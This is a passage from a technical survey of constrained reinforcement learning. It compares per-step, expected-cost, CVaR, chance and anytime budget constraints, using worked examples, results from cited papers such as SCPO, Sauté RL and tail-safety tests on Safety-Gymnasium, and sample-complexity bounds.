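Dₜ = max(c(sₜ, aₜ) − Mₜ, 0)

If the costs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the charges are 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. They add up to 0.6, the highest cost. The state has to include Mₜ, since the charge depends on it, and the charges must not be discounted.

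*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCPO, an algorithm based on this idea. It works much like CPO but puts the budget on the sum of the charges, so it limits the expected maximum cost of an episode to w. In theory, every update keeps the expected maximum within that limit.

A limit on the expected maximum cost doesn't limit the maximum in every episode. If the highest cost is 1 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, the expected maximum is 0.1. The policy satisfies the limit w = 0.1, even though the highest cost in some episodes is ten times that. With an indicator cost, only the first violation in an episode raises the maximum, so the expected maximum is exactly the probability that an episode contains a violation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible and recommend a separate safety monitor for critical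 uses.

Their formal problem starts from an even weaker condition, that the expected cost at each step is at most w. They present the limit on the expected maximum cost over an episode as a way of rewriting this condition, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and one of them, chosen uniformly at random, has a cost of 1 while the rest have a cost of 0. The expected cost is 0.01 at every step, but the expected maximum is 1. The rewritten constraint is therefore stricter, which doesn't make policies less safe but can rule out some that the original allowed.

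They tested SCPO on 14 tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym. In three of the tasks, a simple robot had to reach a goal without touching pillars, and each step in contact with a pillar had a cost of 1. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training. TRPO, or trust region policy optimization, is a predecessor of PPO.

| Number of pillars | TRPO, no constraint | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SCPO |
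|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 3.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

SCPO earned about as much reward as the other methods with one or four pillars, and about 7% less than unconstrained TRPO with eight. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. SCPO was much better than the other methods at avoiding violations, but with eight pillars the robot still touched one for about a quarter of a step per episode on average.

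All the constrained algorithms in this test had a limit of zero. An expected maximum cost of zero and an expected total cost of zero both mean no cost at any step, so CPO and SCPO had to meet the same condition. SCPO's advantage must therefore come from how it learns. One likely reason is that SCPO doesn't discount late violations, whereas CPO discounted them with γ = 0.99 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

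The running maximum also makes the critic harder to train. Once an episode has passed its worst moment, all later charges are zero, so most of the critic's training examples have a target of zero. Zhao and colleagues discard enough of these examples that they no longer outnumber the rest. In a drone task, costs came close to zero only with this correction.

For limits above zero, the translation also fails to track the total cost. After one step with a cost of 0.5, the agent can incur the same cost at every later step without increasing the running maximum. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining the running maximum with an ordinary budget on the same cost. The paper trains simulated robot hands, for which some unsafe movements are tolerable if rare, while others are critical. Its limit on the maximum again applies only to the average over episodes.

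### Adding the variance

To cover more than the average episode, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended SCPO to take account of how much the maximum varies. Their algorithm, ASCPO, requires

mean of the maximum + k × variance of the maximum ≤ w

where the designer chooses k. Suppose an episode's highest cost is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0. With w = 0.01, SCPO allows a q of 1%. ASCPO with k = 10 allows only about 0.09%.

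The paper proves that the maximum stays below the left-hand side with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This guarantee can be weak. If q = 1% and no policy has a lower variance, ψ is 0.0099. With k = 10, the left-hand side is 0.109 and the guaranteed probability is about 50%, although 99% of episodes are below 0.109. Raising k to 100 increases the guaranteed probability to 99%, but it also raises the left-hand side to 1, which no episode can exceed. If some policy never incurs any cost, its variance is 0, so ψ is 0 and the guaranteed probability is 0 for every k. In the paper's robot tests, ASCPO still handled per-step constraints better than existing methods.

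### The remaining budget as a moving limit

A budget can also become a per-step constraint whose limit changes with the remaining budget. For example, without discounting, a drone that starts with 100 units of energy and has used 60 can use at most 40 at the next step. No fixed per-step limit can replace a limit on the total.

With discounting, let ηₜ be the remaining budget at step t, measured in the units of that step. At the start, η₀ = d. The discounted costs before step t have used up part of d. A cost at step t has a weight of γᵗ, so the unspent part has to be divided by γᵗ:

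ηₜ = (d − Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵏ c(sₖ, aₖ)) / γᵗ

Writing the same formula for step t + 1 subtracts one more cost and divides by γ once more, which gives

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

The constraint on each step is now c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ηₜ. If every step satisfies it, ηₜ never becomes negative, so the discounted total never exceeds d. If one step violates it, ηₜ₊₁ is negative and stays negative for the rest of the episode, because costs can't be negative. The total therefore stays within d exactly when every step satisfies its constraint.

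Dividing by γ acts like interest on the unspent budget. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 5 falls to 3.03 after a first step with a cost of 2, then grows by about 1% with every step that costs nothing. After enough of these steps, even a small budget can cover the cost of a disaster.

An agent that only checks the limit at each step may reach a state where every action exceeds it. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a limit of 0.1 when every available action has a safety cost of 0.5. A drone with 40 units of energy that needs 50 to get home is in the same position as a car that can no longer stop before the wall. To avoid such states, the agent has to stay in the feasible set, which now contains pairs of a state and a remaining budget.

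This translation changes the meaning of an expected-cost budget by limiting the total cost in every episode, so low-cost episodes can no longer offset a high-cost one. With η₀ = 0.01, the delivery robot can't risk a fall at all, because a fall has a cost of 1. It has to take the long route every time and earns 6 instead of 8.

### Which translations are exact

In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to connect their seven constraint formulas. They conclude that two formulas are general enough to express most of the others. One limits the expected cost at each step, and the other limits the actual cost at each step with probability 1. Both allow a different threshold for each step. The results depend on what a threshold is allowed to depend on:

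| Original constraint | Rewritten constraint | If the thresholds are fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on the expected total | Expected cost at each step | Not equivalent |
| Limit on the total of every episode | Cost at each step, with probability 1 | Not equivalent, unless η is in the state |
| Limit on the probability of any violation | Probability of a violation at each step | Stricter than the original |

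A small example shows why the first two rows fail. Suppose an episode has two steps, nothing is random, γ = 1 and the budget is 1. Policy A has a cost of 1 at the first step only, policy B has a cost of 1 at the second step only, and policy C has a cost of 1 at both. The budget allows A and B but not C. A fixed threshold must be at least 1 at the first step to allow A and at least 1 at the second to allow B, so any thresholds that allow both policies also allow C.

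The proofs in the survey avoid this by using thresholds that move. For a limit on the total of every episode, the threshold at each step is ηₜ, which depends on what the agent has already spent. That is a fixed rule once the state includes η, so the translation is exact for the enlarged state. (The lemma in the survey adds up costs only to the step before the one it limits. The sum has to include the current step, as it does in the proof.)

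For an expected-cost budget, the threshold is the average of ηₜ over all possible episodes, which depends on the policy. The inequality holds for each policy separately, but the agent can't check it while acting. To find the threshold, the agent would need to know its policy's average cost at every earlier step, and with that information it could check the budget directly. Adding η to the state doesn't help, because η records only the cost incurred in the current episode.

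The third row needs no moving thresholds. If an episode has 100 steps and the violation probability at each is at most 0.01%, the probability of any violation is at most 1% by Boole's inequality. The agent loses some freedom, because it can't take a higher risk at one step even if it takes none at the others.

The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues defines its general problem more carefully. The agent learns each step's threshold only on reaching that step, so the threshold can depend on the history. This makes it valid to rewrite a limit on every episode's total cost as a per-step constraint. Wachi and colleagues say that ordinary expected-cost budgets lie outside their framework, but they include a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, which is such a budget.

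The two-room example of Heck and colleagues shows why a limit on the probability of disaster can't, in general, be rewritten as a constraint with a fixed threshold that must hold with probability 1. The limit in the example is 50%, so the agent may choose the disastrous action in either room but not in both. A constraint that must hold with probability 1 applies to each possible episode separately. If it allows an episode with a disaster in the left room and one with a disaster in the right room, it also allows the policy that causes both. To rule out that policy while still allowing a disaster in either room alone, the threshold would have to depend on the whole policy.

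### Lyapunov functions

An expected-cost budget has an exact local form if each state gets an allowance in advance. In control theory, engineers prove that a system is stable by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system moves. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow and colleagues use such a function to divide a budget among states.

Let L(s) be the expected cost that the agent may still incur from state s onwards. It must never be negative, and for the starting state it must be at most d. The policy then has to satisfy one condition in every state:

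E[c(s, a) + L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

The average is over the policy's choice of action and the next state s′. The expected cost of the current step plus the average allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Applying this condition at each step in turn shows that L(s₀) is at least the expected cost of the whole episode, so any policy that satisfies the condition in every state stays within the budget.

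For the delivery robot, let L be 0.01 at the depot, 1 in the fallen state and 0 after a delivery. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, the condition at the depot is 0.02p × 1 ≤ 0.01, so p can be up to 0.5, the same limit that the budget sets.

In larger problems, a good L is hard to find. Chow and colleagues start from a policy that already meets the budget and compute its expected future cost from each state. They then spread the unused part of the budget over the episode. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the starting policy has an expected cost of 0.2, and every episode has ten steps. The unused 0.3 adds 0.03 per step. The condition then allows the agent's choice at each step to raise the expected future cost by at most 0.03, compared with following the starting policy. Ten such increases bring the expected total to at most 0.5. The algorithm finds the best policy under these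 conditions, computes a new L from it and repeats. If the calculations are exact, every policy along the way stays within the budget.

A fixed L usually excludes some policies that the budget would allow. In the two-room example, allowances of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right permit a disaster only in the left room. Allowances of 0.5 each permit a coin toss between the two actions in each room, but not a certain disaster in either. Every such division is safe, but none permits every policy that the budget does. If L equals the expected future cost of the best policy, that policy is still allowed, because it satisfies the condition exactly. The designer doesn't know that function beforehand, so the algorithm has to keep updating L.

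Although the conditions apply in every state, they constrain only averages. They keep a policy's expected cost within budget, but a fall can still occur in an unlucky episode.

For continuous actions, later work by Chow and colleagues uses a learned critic and moves each proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies a linear approximation of the condition, much as a barrier filter does. Zhao and colleagues point out that violations can still occur with such methods, because the critic's estimate of an action's future cost may be wrong and the linear approximation adds more error.

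## Limits on every episode and on the worst episodes

Under an expected-cost budget, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. A per-step constraint prevents this but does not account for how costs add up over an episode. Several intermediate conditions limit an episode's total cost, as a budget does, but apply to the high-cost episodes instead of the average.

### Four conditions on the total

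Let C be the total cost of one episode and d the budget. The conditions are:

- a chance limit, P(C > d) ≤ δ, which lets at most a fraction δ of episodes go over budget
- a CVaR limit, under which the most expensive fraction α of episodes may cost at most d on average
- an every-episode budget, C ≤ d with probability 1
- an anytime budget, under which the running total stays at or below d at every step, with probability 1

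The delivery robot shows how much they differ. A fall costs 1 and happens on 2% of short-route trips, and the budget is again 0.01:

| Limit | Largest share of trips by the short route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance limit, δ = 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Expected-cost budget | 50% | 8 |
| CVaR limit, α = 10% | 5% | 6.2 |
| Every-episode or anytime budget | 0% | 6 |

In the third row, the robot falls on 0.1% of its trips. The worst 10% of trips include all of these falls, so 1% of the trips in that group end in a fall, and the group's average cost is 0.01.

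If d is the same for every limit and α = δ, part of this order holds in every problem. An anytime budget implies an every-episode budget, because the last running total is the episode's total. An every-episode budget implies a CVaR limit, because no group of episodes can average more than d if none exceeds it. A CVaR limit implies an expected-cost budget, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average over all episodes. It also implies the chance limit. If α and δ are 10%, for example, and more than 10% of episodes went over budget, the worst 10% would all be over, so their average would break the CVaR limit.

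A policy can meet either the chance limit or the expected-cost budget while breaking the other. With d = 25, a policy that costs 26 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has an average cost of 23.4, which is within budget, but it exceeds 25 in 90% of episodes. A policy that costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 10,000 in the rest satisfies a 10% chance limit, but its average cost of 500 is far over budget. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that chance limits ignore how large the cost is once it passes the threshold. They recommend CVaR when rare losses can be very large, as in finance.

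CVaR with α = 100% is the ordinary expected cost, and as α approaches 0 the limit approaches an every-episode budget. If a disaster has cost K > d, the CVaR limit caps its probability at αd/K, compared with d/K for an expected-cost budget. For example, if a fall has a cost of 100 and d is 25, a 10% CVaR limit allows falls in at most 2.5% of episodes instead of 25%. The limit still applies to an average over the worst tenth of episodes, so one episode in a thousand can have a cost of 2,500.

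When disturbances are unbounded, like the gusts that push the drone towards the wall, there may be no policy that keeps every episode within budget, but chance and CVaR limits can still distinguish good policies from bad ones.

### Learning with a CVaR or chance limit

CVaR seems awkward to optimise, because which episodes count as the worst depends on the policy. Chow and colleagues use a formula that avoids sorting the episodes:

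CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α

Suppose 80% of episodes cost 0, 15% cost 20 and 5% cost 100. Half of the worst 10% cost 100 and half cost 20, so they average 60. The formula gives 80 for ν = 0, 60 for ν = 20 and 100 for ν = 100, and the minimum, 60, is the correct average. For a fixed ν, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so a Lagrange multiplier can enforce the limit. The algorithm adjusts the policy, ν and the multiplier together. The agent also needs the running total of costs in its state, because a further cost matters only if it takes the total past ν. Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

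A chance limit is an expected-cost budget of δ on a different cost, which is 1 if the episode's total cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. When δ is small, this new cost is almost always 0, which makes it as hard to learn from as a rare disaster.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the count of overspending episodes with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, whatever its distribution. It guarantees the chance limit if

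μ + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d

For δ = 10% the square root is 3, so with a budget of 25 and a mean cost of 10, the standard deviation can be at most 5. For δ = 1% the square root is 9.95, and the standard deviation can be at most 1.5.

The condition is stricter than a CVaR limit with the same budget and fraction, because it must hold for the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation. For the delivery robot with δ = 10%, the condition allows the short route on about one trip in 1,800, compared with one in 20 under the CVaR limit.

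To estimate the variance, the algorithm, called Canary, needs the average of C². It can write C² as a sum over steps by adding y, the total cost before the current step, to the state and having each step contribute c² + 2yc. For costs of 3 and then 4, the contributions are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of 7. Canary can then make CPO-style updates within a trust region. If no policy in the region meets both the Cantelli condition and the mean budget, it takes a recovery step, restoring the mean budget first.

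Canary was the only method that reliably stayed within the chance limit during training in all three of Tangri and Calliess's test environments. As with CPO, the theory bounds how far an update can exceed the limit but doesn't guarantee that the update stays within it, and the theory ignores estimation error. Tangri and Calliess claim that the estimates are stable for tasks with frequent costs. But if a robot falls once in 10,000 trips and otherwise has no cost, most batches show a mean and a standard deviation of zero, so Canary would miss the danger just as a count would.

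### Putting the remaining budget in the state

An agent with a budget for every episode doesn't need to estimate averages or tails if it knows how much of the budget remains. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), where "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget to the state, using the recursion from the last section. The agent receives its normal reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, and a fixed penalty at every step once it is negative.

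When costs are never negative, an overspent balance can't recover, so the every-episode and anytime budgets are the same condition.

With an infinite penalty, the best policy would never risk overspending if it could avoid it. Learning algorithms can't work with infinite numbers, so Sauté RL uses a large finite penalty n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. But for any finite n, the agent may still overspend if the reward is high enough. The n needed to prevent this grows as the danger gets rarer, just as a Lagrange multiplier does under a budget of zero.

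The method changes only the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues tested it with three model-free algorithms and two model-based ones. The agent can take risks while its balance is high and become careful as the balance runs down. If training episodes start with different balances, a single policy can serve many budgets, and the designer can choose a budget after training.

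*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, imposes different limits within the same framework by changing the penalty, which applies only to episodes that go over budget. If the penalty is λ times the episode's total cost, a large enough λ guarantees that the policy meets the expected-cost budget, and an infinite λ enforces the budget in every episode. If the penalty is λ times only the excess over the budget, the best policy also solves a problem with a limit on the average excess, which is closely related to CVaR.

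In their example, two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The budget is 4. An ordinary multiplier λ penalizes every route for its cost, so the third route is best only when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. If the multiplier applies only to the costs of routes that exceed the budget, λ above 1 is enough. A budget on every episode allows only the third route, which earns 3. A budget on expected cost also allows taking the third route half the time and one of the others half the time, for an expected reward of 5.5.

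### Anytime budgets and the knapsack problem

Some resources can be replenished. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, represent a refuelling stop as a negative cost. Suppose a car starts with a full 50-litre tank and drives a stretch that needs 60 litres, with a 30-litre refill at the end. Its final total is 60 − 30 = 30 litres, within the budget of 50, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the pump. With negative costs, an every-episode budget can therefore allow a trip that an anytime budget rules out.

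Under an anytime budget, a policy that ignores how much it has already used can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a drone has 2 units of energy, and its first leg uses 1 or 2 units with equal probability, depending on the wind. Taking a photograph then uses 1 unit and earns 100. A drone that doesn't track its energy must always skip the photograph, while one that does can take it whenever the first leg used only 1 unit, earning 50 on average. This gap grows without limit as the photograph's value increases. If the state includes the running total, some deterministic policy is optimal, whereas an expected-cost budget can require a randomized one.

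Finding that policy can be very hard. McMahan and Zhu show that one special case is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. At each step the agent either takes an item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or skips it. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

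An expected-cost budget avoids the difficulty because the agent can take an item with some probability. Suppose the budget is 10, item A has weight 6 and value 12, and items B and C each have weight 5 and value 9. The best set that fits is B and C, with a value of 18. Under an expected-cost budget, the agent can always take A and also take B 80% of the time, for an average value of 19.2 and an average weight of 10. The total weight exceeds 10 in four out of five episodes. A linear program finds such a mixture quickly.

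With two anytime budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. Suppose a robot can run each of its jobs on either of two batteries, and each battery holds exactly half of the energy the jobs need. The robot has to split the jobs into two groups that need equal energy, and there may be no fast way to tell whether such a split exists.

McMahan and Zhu list every running total of cost the agent can reach by taking only actions that are safe at the time, and solve an ordinary MDP in which each state is paired with a total. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25, there are at most 26 totals. With arbitrary decimal costs, the number of totals can double at every step, and their exact method took about a minute on problems with only 15 steps.

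The algorithm keeps the list short by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, so over H steps the recorded total is too low by at most H units. With a unit of ε/H, the policy collects at least as much reward as the best compliant policy and exceeds the budget by at most ε. With a 10% overrun allowed, the algorithm took two seconds on problems with 100 steps.

A designer who can't accept any overspending can run the same algorithm with a slightly smaller budget, but this may sharply reduce the best achievable reward. In a knapsack problem where the only valuable item weighs 10, for example, a budget of 9.99 rules that item out. On random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps, the algorithm earned similar rewards with the original and smaller budgets, even in the trials where the rewards differed most.

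In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) extended the positive result to chance limits, which had no known fast method, even an approximate one. The algorithm works on models with finitely many states and handles expected-cost, chance, every-episode and anytime limits, alone or combined. For example, a vehicle could have an anytime limit on fuel, an expected limit on emissions and a chance limit on wear.

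At each step the agent chooses an action and also an allowance for every possible next state. For an expected cost, the current cost plus the average of these allowances must not exceed the current allowance. The Lyapunov method in the last section fixes the allowances in advance. Here the agent chooses them, so in the two-room example it can give the whole allowance to either room. There are too many combinations of allowances to try, so the algorithm chooses the allowance for one next state at a time and rounds the running sum.

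For a fixed number of constraints, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the model. The policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limits, and it exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance limit with budget d and permitted probability δ, the total cost exceeds d + ε with probability at most δ + ε. McMahan's lower bounds show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general unless P = NP.

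### Blocking actions the budget can't cover

An agent can also use its remaining budget to rule out actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) calls this budget-conditioned reachability. The method first ignores reward and learns Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s. The agent may then take an action only if Q(s, a) is no more than its remaining budget. This is meant to keep the agent in the feasible set, which here contains pairs of a state and a remaining budget.

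If nothing in the environment is random, the rule is exact. It permits precisely the deterministic policies whose total cost stays within the budget.

Random transitions break the argument, because the agent may land in a state whose lowest expected cost exceeds the money left. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the balance differently. With V(s′) as the lowest expected cost from the new state s′, the new balance is

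V(s′) + (remaining budget − Q(s, a))/γ

Each new state receives the minimum it needs plus the unused slack. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.02 and γ = 1. The short route has a Q of 0.02, so the robot may take it. After a safe delivery its balance is 0, but after a fall its balance is 1, which is 50 times the original budget and exactly covers the cost of the fall. The balance equals the original budget only on average, so the theorem for random environments guarantees only that the expected cost stays within budget.

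The rule can also be stricter than the budget it enforces. With a budget of 0.01, the robot can't take the short route and earns 6, although choosing between the routes with equal probability would meet the budget and earn 8 on average. In a grid-world test, the loss of reward was small and disappeared as the environment became less random.

The method learns only from recorded data. Its average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks of a standard benchmark, and it earned the highest reward of the safe methods on 16 of them. However, costs varied widely around the averages. On one navigation task, the mean cost was 0.79 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 2.10 times the budget. In a simulation based on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, the trained agent reached its destination 88% of the time and had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains. Another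 method reduced the rate to 11% but never reached the destination.

### Violations that aren't spending

A remaining budget makes sense only if small violations use something up. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) study simulated walking, where excessive joint torque is a sign that the gait is getting worse, and low torque earlier doesn't make up for it.

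One method converts each step's cost c into a probability of survival, e^(−λc), where λ is a sensitivity setting. Reward counts only while this imaginary survival lasts, and the constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving to a randomly chosen time. On a humanoid with 90 muscles, the method matched the gait realism of an earlier one and peaked after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the earlier method.

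This condition can't be consistently ranked by strictness against the others. With λ = 1, a total cost of 10 leaves a survival probability of about 0.005%, so raising the cost to 1,000 hardly changes that probability. Milosevic and colleagues prove that two policies can have the same survival probability while the expected cost of one is arbitrarily large.

### How large the tails are in practice

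The most direct evidence on the worst episodes comes from Tetteh and Fleming, who tested trained agents on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes, which gives the CVaR for the worst 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25.

In the navigation task PointGoal1, a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows five standard algorithms, all designed for an expected-cost budget, with three or four training runs each. FOCOPS, like CPO, limits how far each update can change the policy.

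| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO gives the clearest example of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in its worst episodes. The worst tenth of its episodes accounts for 13.9 of the mean cost of 19, and the other nine tenths average under 6. On two other navigation tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the worst episodes cost between 246 and 455. Across all three tasks, the worst episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

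However, eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also had a mean cost above 25, which means the algorithm missed the budget it was designed to meet. Their large tails are therefore weak evidence of what can happen when the budget is met. CPO met the budget but earned about a ninth of the reward of the best methods.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. The first used reachability critics, including a version of RESPO, and the second put the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL does. The third raised the Lagrange multiplier according to the costs of the worst recent episodes. The fourth trained a critic to predict the distribution of future costs and penalized the upper end of that distribution. None of the 38 training runs produced a tail-safe policy with a useful reward. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the reward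 towards zero, while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130.

A tail-safe policy for PointGoal1 does exist, because the hazards don't move and a robot that starts clear of them and stands still has no cost. The training methods failed to find even this useless policy, which suggests that the problem is partly in learning and not only a conflict between reward and safety. Each configuration had only one run, and Sauté RL had only four settings, so better tuning might help.

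The results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated creature has to move without exceeding a speed limit. Here the researchers used OQ-SAC, which explores optimistically and penalizes the upper end of the predicted cost distribution:

| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
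| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run except one on Walker2d, where the figure was 28.3. On average, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were not tail-safe on any of four navigation tasks.

The locomotion tasks didn't require a special method for the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean cost was also tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on the same two tasks when its training budget was 10 or 5 instead of 25, although each setting had only one run. A smaller expected-cost budget can therefore control the tail in some tasks, but isn't guaranteed to.

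Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget and had high rewards. On PointButton1, only 7% were within budget. Their explanation fits these results, but the successes were all on locomotion tasks and the failures were all on navigation tasks, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be the cause. For instance, a running robot can stay under a speed limit by slowing down, whereas a navigating robot may have hazards between it and its goal.

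They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With two hazards, 94 of 100 test episodes were within budget, which would satisfy a 10% chance limit. But the worst ten episodes averaged 116, so the six that went over budget must have averaged at least 177. That policy earned almost no reward. With one hazard, the agent earned a reward of 27.9 and kept 90 episodes within budget, but the worst ten still averaged 41. These tail figures each depend on only ten episodes, so they are much less precise than the means.

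### A disaster that fits the budget

Even an anytime budget permits any single event whose cost is at most d. If a fall costs 20 and the budget is 25, the robot can fall once in every episode.

The designer can fix this with a much smaller cost per fall than the millions needed under an expected-cost budget, because an every-episode budget limits each episode rather than the average. Raising the cost of a fall to 26 makes it larger than the whole budget, so an every-episode budget bans falls completely. At the same cost, an expected-cost budget would still allow falls in up to 96% of episodes, and a 10% CVaR limit would allow them in up to 9.6%.

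This works only if the cost reflects how severe an event is, and in the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks it doesn't. Discounting also makes the remaining budget grow after each harmless step, so the limit can allow an event later that it rules out at the start. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5, a fall that costs 20 exceeds the budget at first but fits within it after 138 harmless steps.

An agent that tracks its remaining budget can also spend all of it in one step. A robot that reaches the end of its route with 25 units unspent has no reason to save them, and may choose a reckless final move if that earns more reward. To prevent this, the designer can add a per-step limit w, so that the cost of each step is at most w or the remaining budget, whichever is smaller.

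## What it takes to guarantee each constraint while learning

A robot that learns on real hardware can do damage long before it has a good policy. An agent that doesn't know the costs or the transition probabilities can guarantee safety during training only if the designer supplies some knowledge in advance. A per-step constraint usually requires more of this knowledge than an expected-cost budget.

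### Regret, violation and sample complexity

Theorems about learning usually bound two quantities over K training episodes, regret and violation. Regret is the total expected reward the agent would have earned by using the best policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode, minus the total expected reward of the policies it used. Violation is the total amount by which the agent's policies exceed the limit.

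Low regret is a good result only if violation is also low, because a robot can lower its regret by exceeding its budget. Under a budget of 0.01, the delivery robot's best policy earns 8 per trip. A robot that always takes the long route earns 6, so its regret after 1,000 trips is 2,000. A robot that always takes the short route earns 10, so its regret is −2,000, but its violation grows by 0.01 per trip.

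In many theorems, total regret over K episodes grows no faster than √K. The bound on average regret per episode then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving that bound takes four times as many episodes.

Other theorems concern sample complexity, the amount of data an algorithm needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Their guarantees apply only to the final policy.

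### The price of meeting a budget exactly

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared two goals. Under "relaxed feasibility", the final policy may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under "strict feasibility", it may not exceed the budget at all. They assume finite numbers of states S and actions A, and a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs this many simulator queries:

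- relaxed feasibility: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
- strict feasibility: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here ζ is the slack, the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. If the agent may slightly exceed the budget, learning requires no more data than it would with no constraint.

The strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². If each step has a cost of at most 1, (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of the largest possible discounted cost. With a slack of 10%, strict satisfaction takes about 100 times as much data, and with a slack of 1%, about 10,000 times as much.

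Satisfying the budget exactly takes many samples when there is little slack. Cost estimates contain errors, so the algorithm has to aim below the budget, which it can do by sometimes using the safest policy instead of the best one. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 10 and uses the whole budget, while the safest earns nothing. If the slack is 0.01, lowering the expected cost by 0.001 means using the safest policy a tenth of the time, which reduces the expected reward by 1. If the slack is 0.001, the algorithm has to use the safest policy every time and loses the whole reward. To keep the loss small, the estimation error has to shrink in proportion to the slack, and making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

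Aiming below the budget is a slightly older idea. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) used it in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* to reach zero violation with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², when the best earlier result was 1/ε⁵. For limits on a long-run average, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an upper bound with the same 1/ζ² factor.

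Most robots can't jump to an arbitrary state, as the simulator allows. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) therefore studies an agent that learns from whole episodes of H steps. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, and the algorithm takes ζ as an input. The zero-violation guarantee covers only the final policy, which picks one of the K training policies at random before each episode. Some of those policies can exceed the budget if others stay far enough below it.

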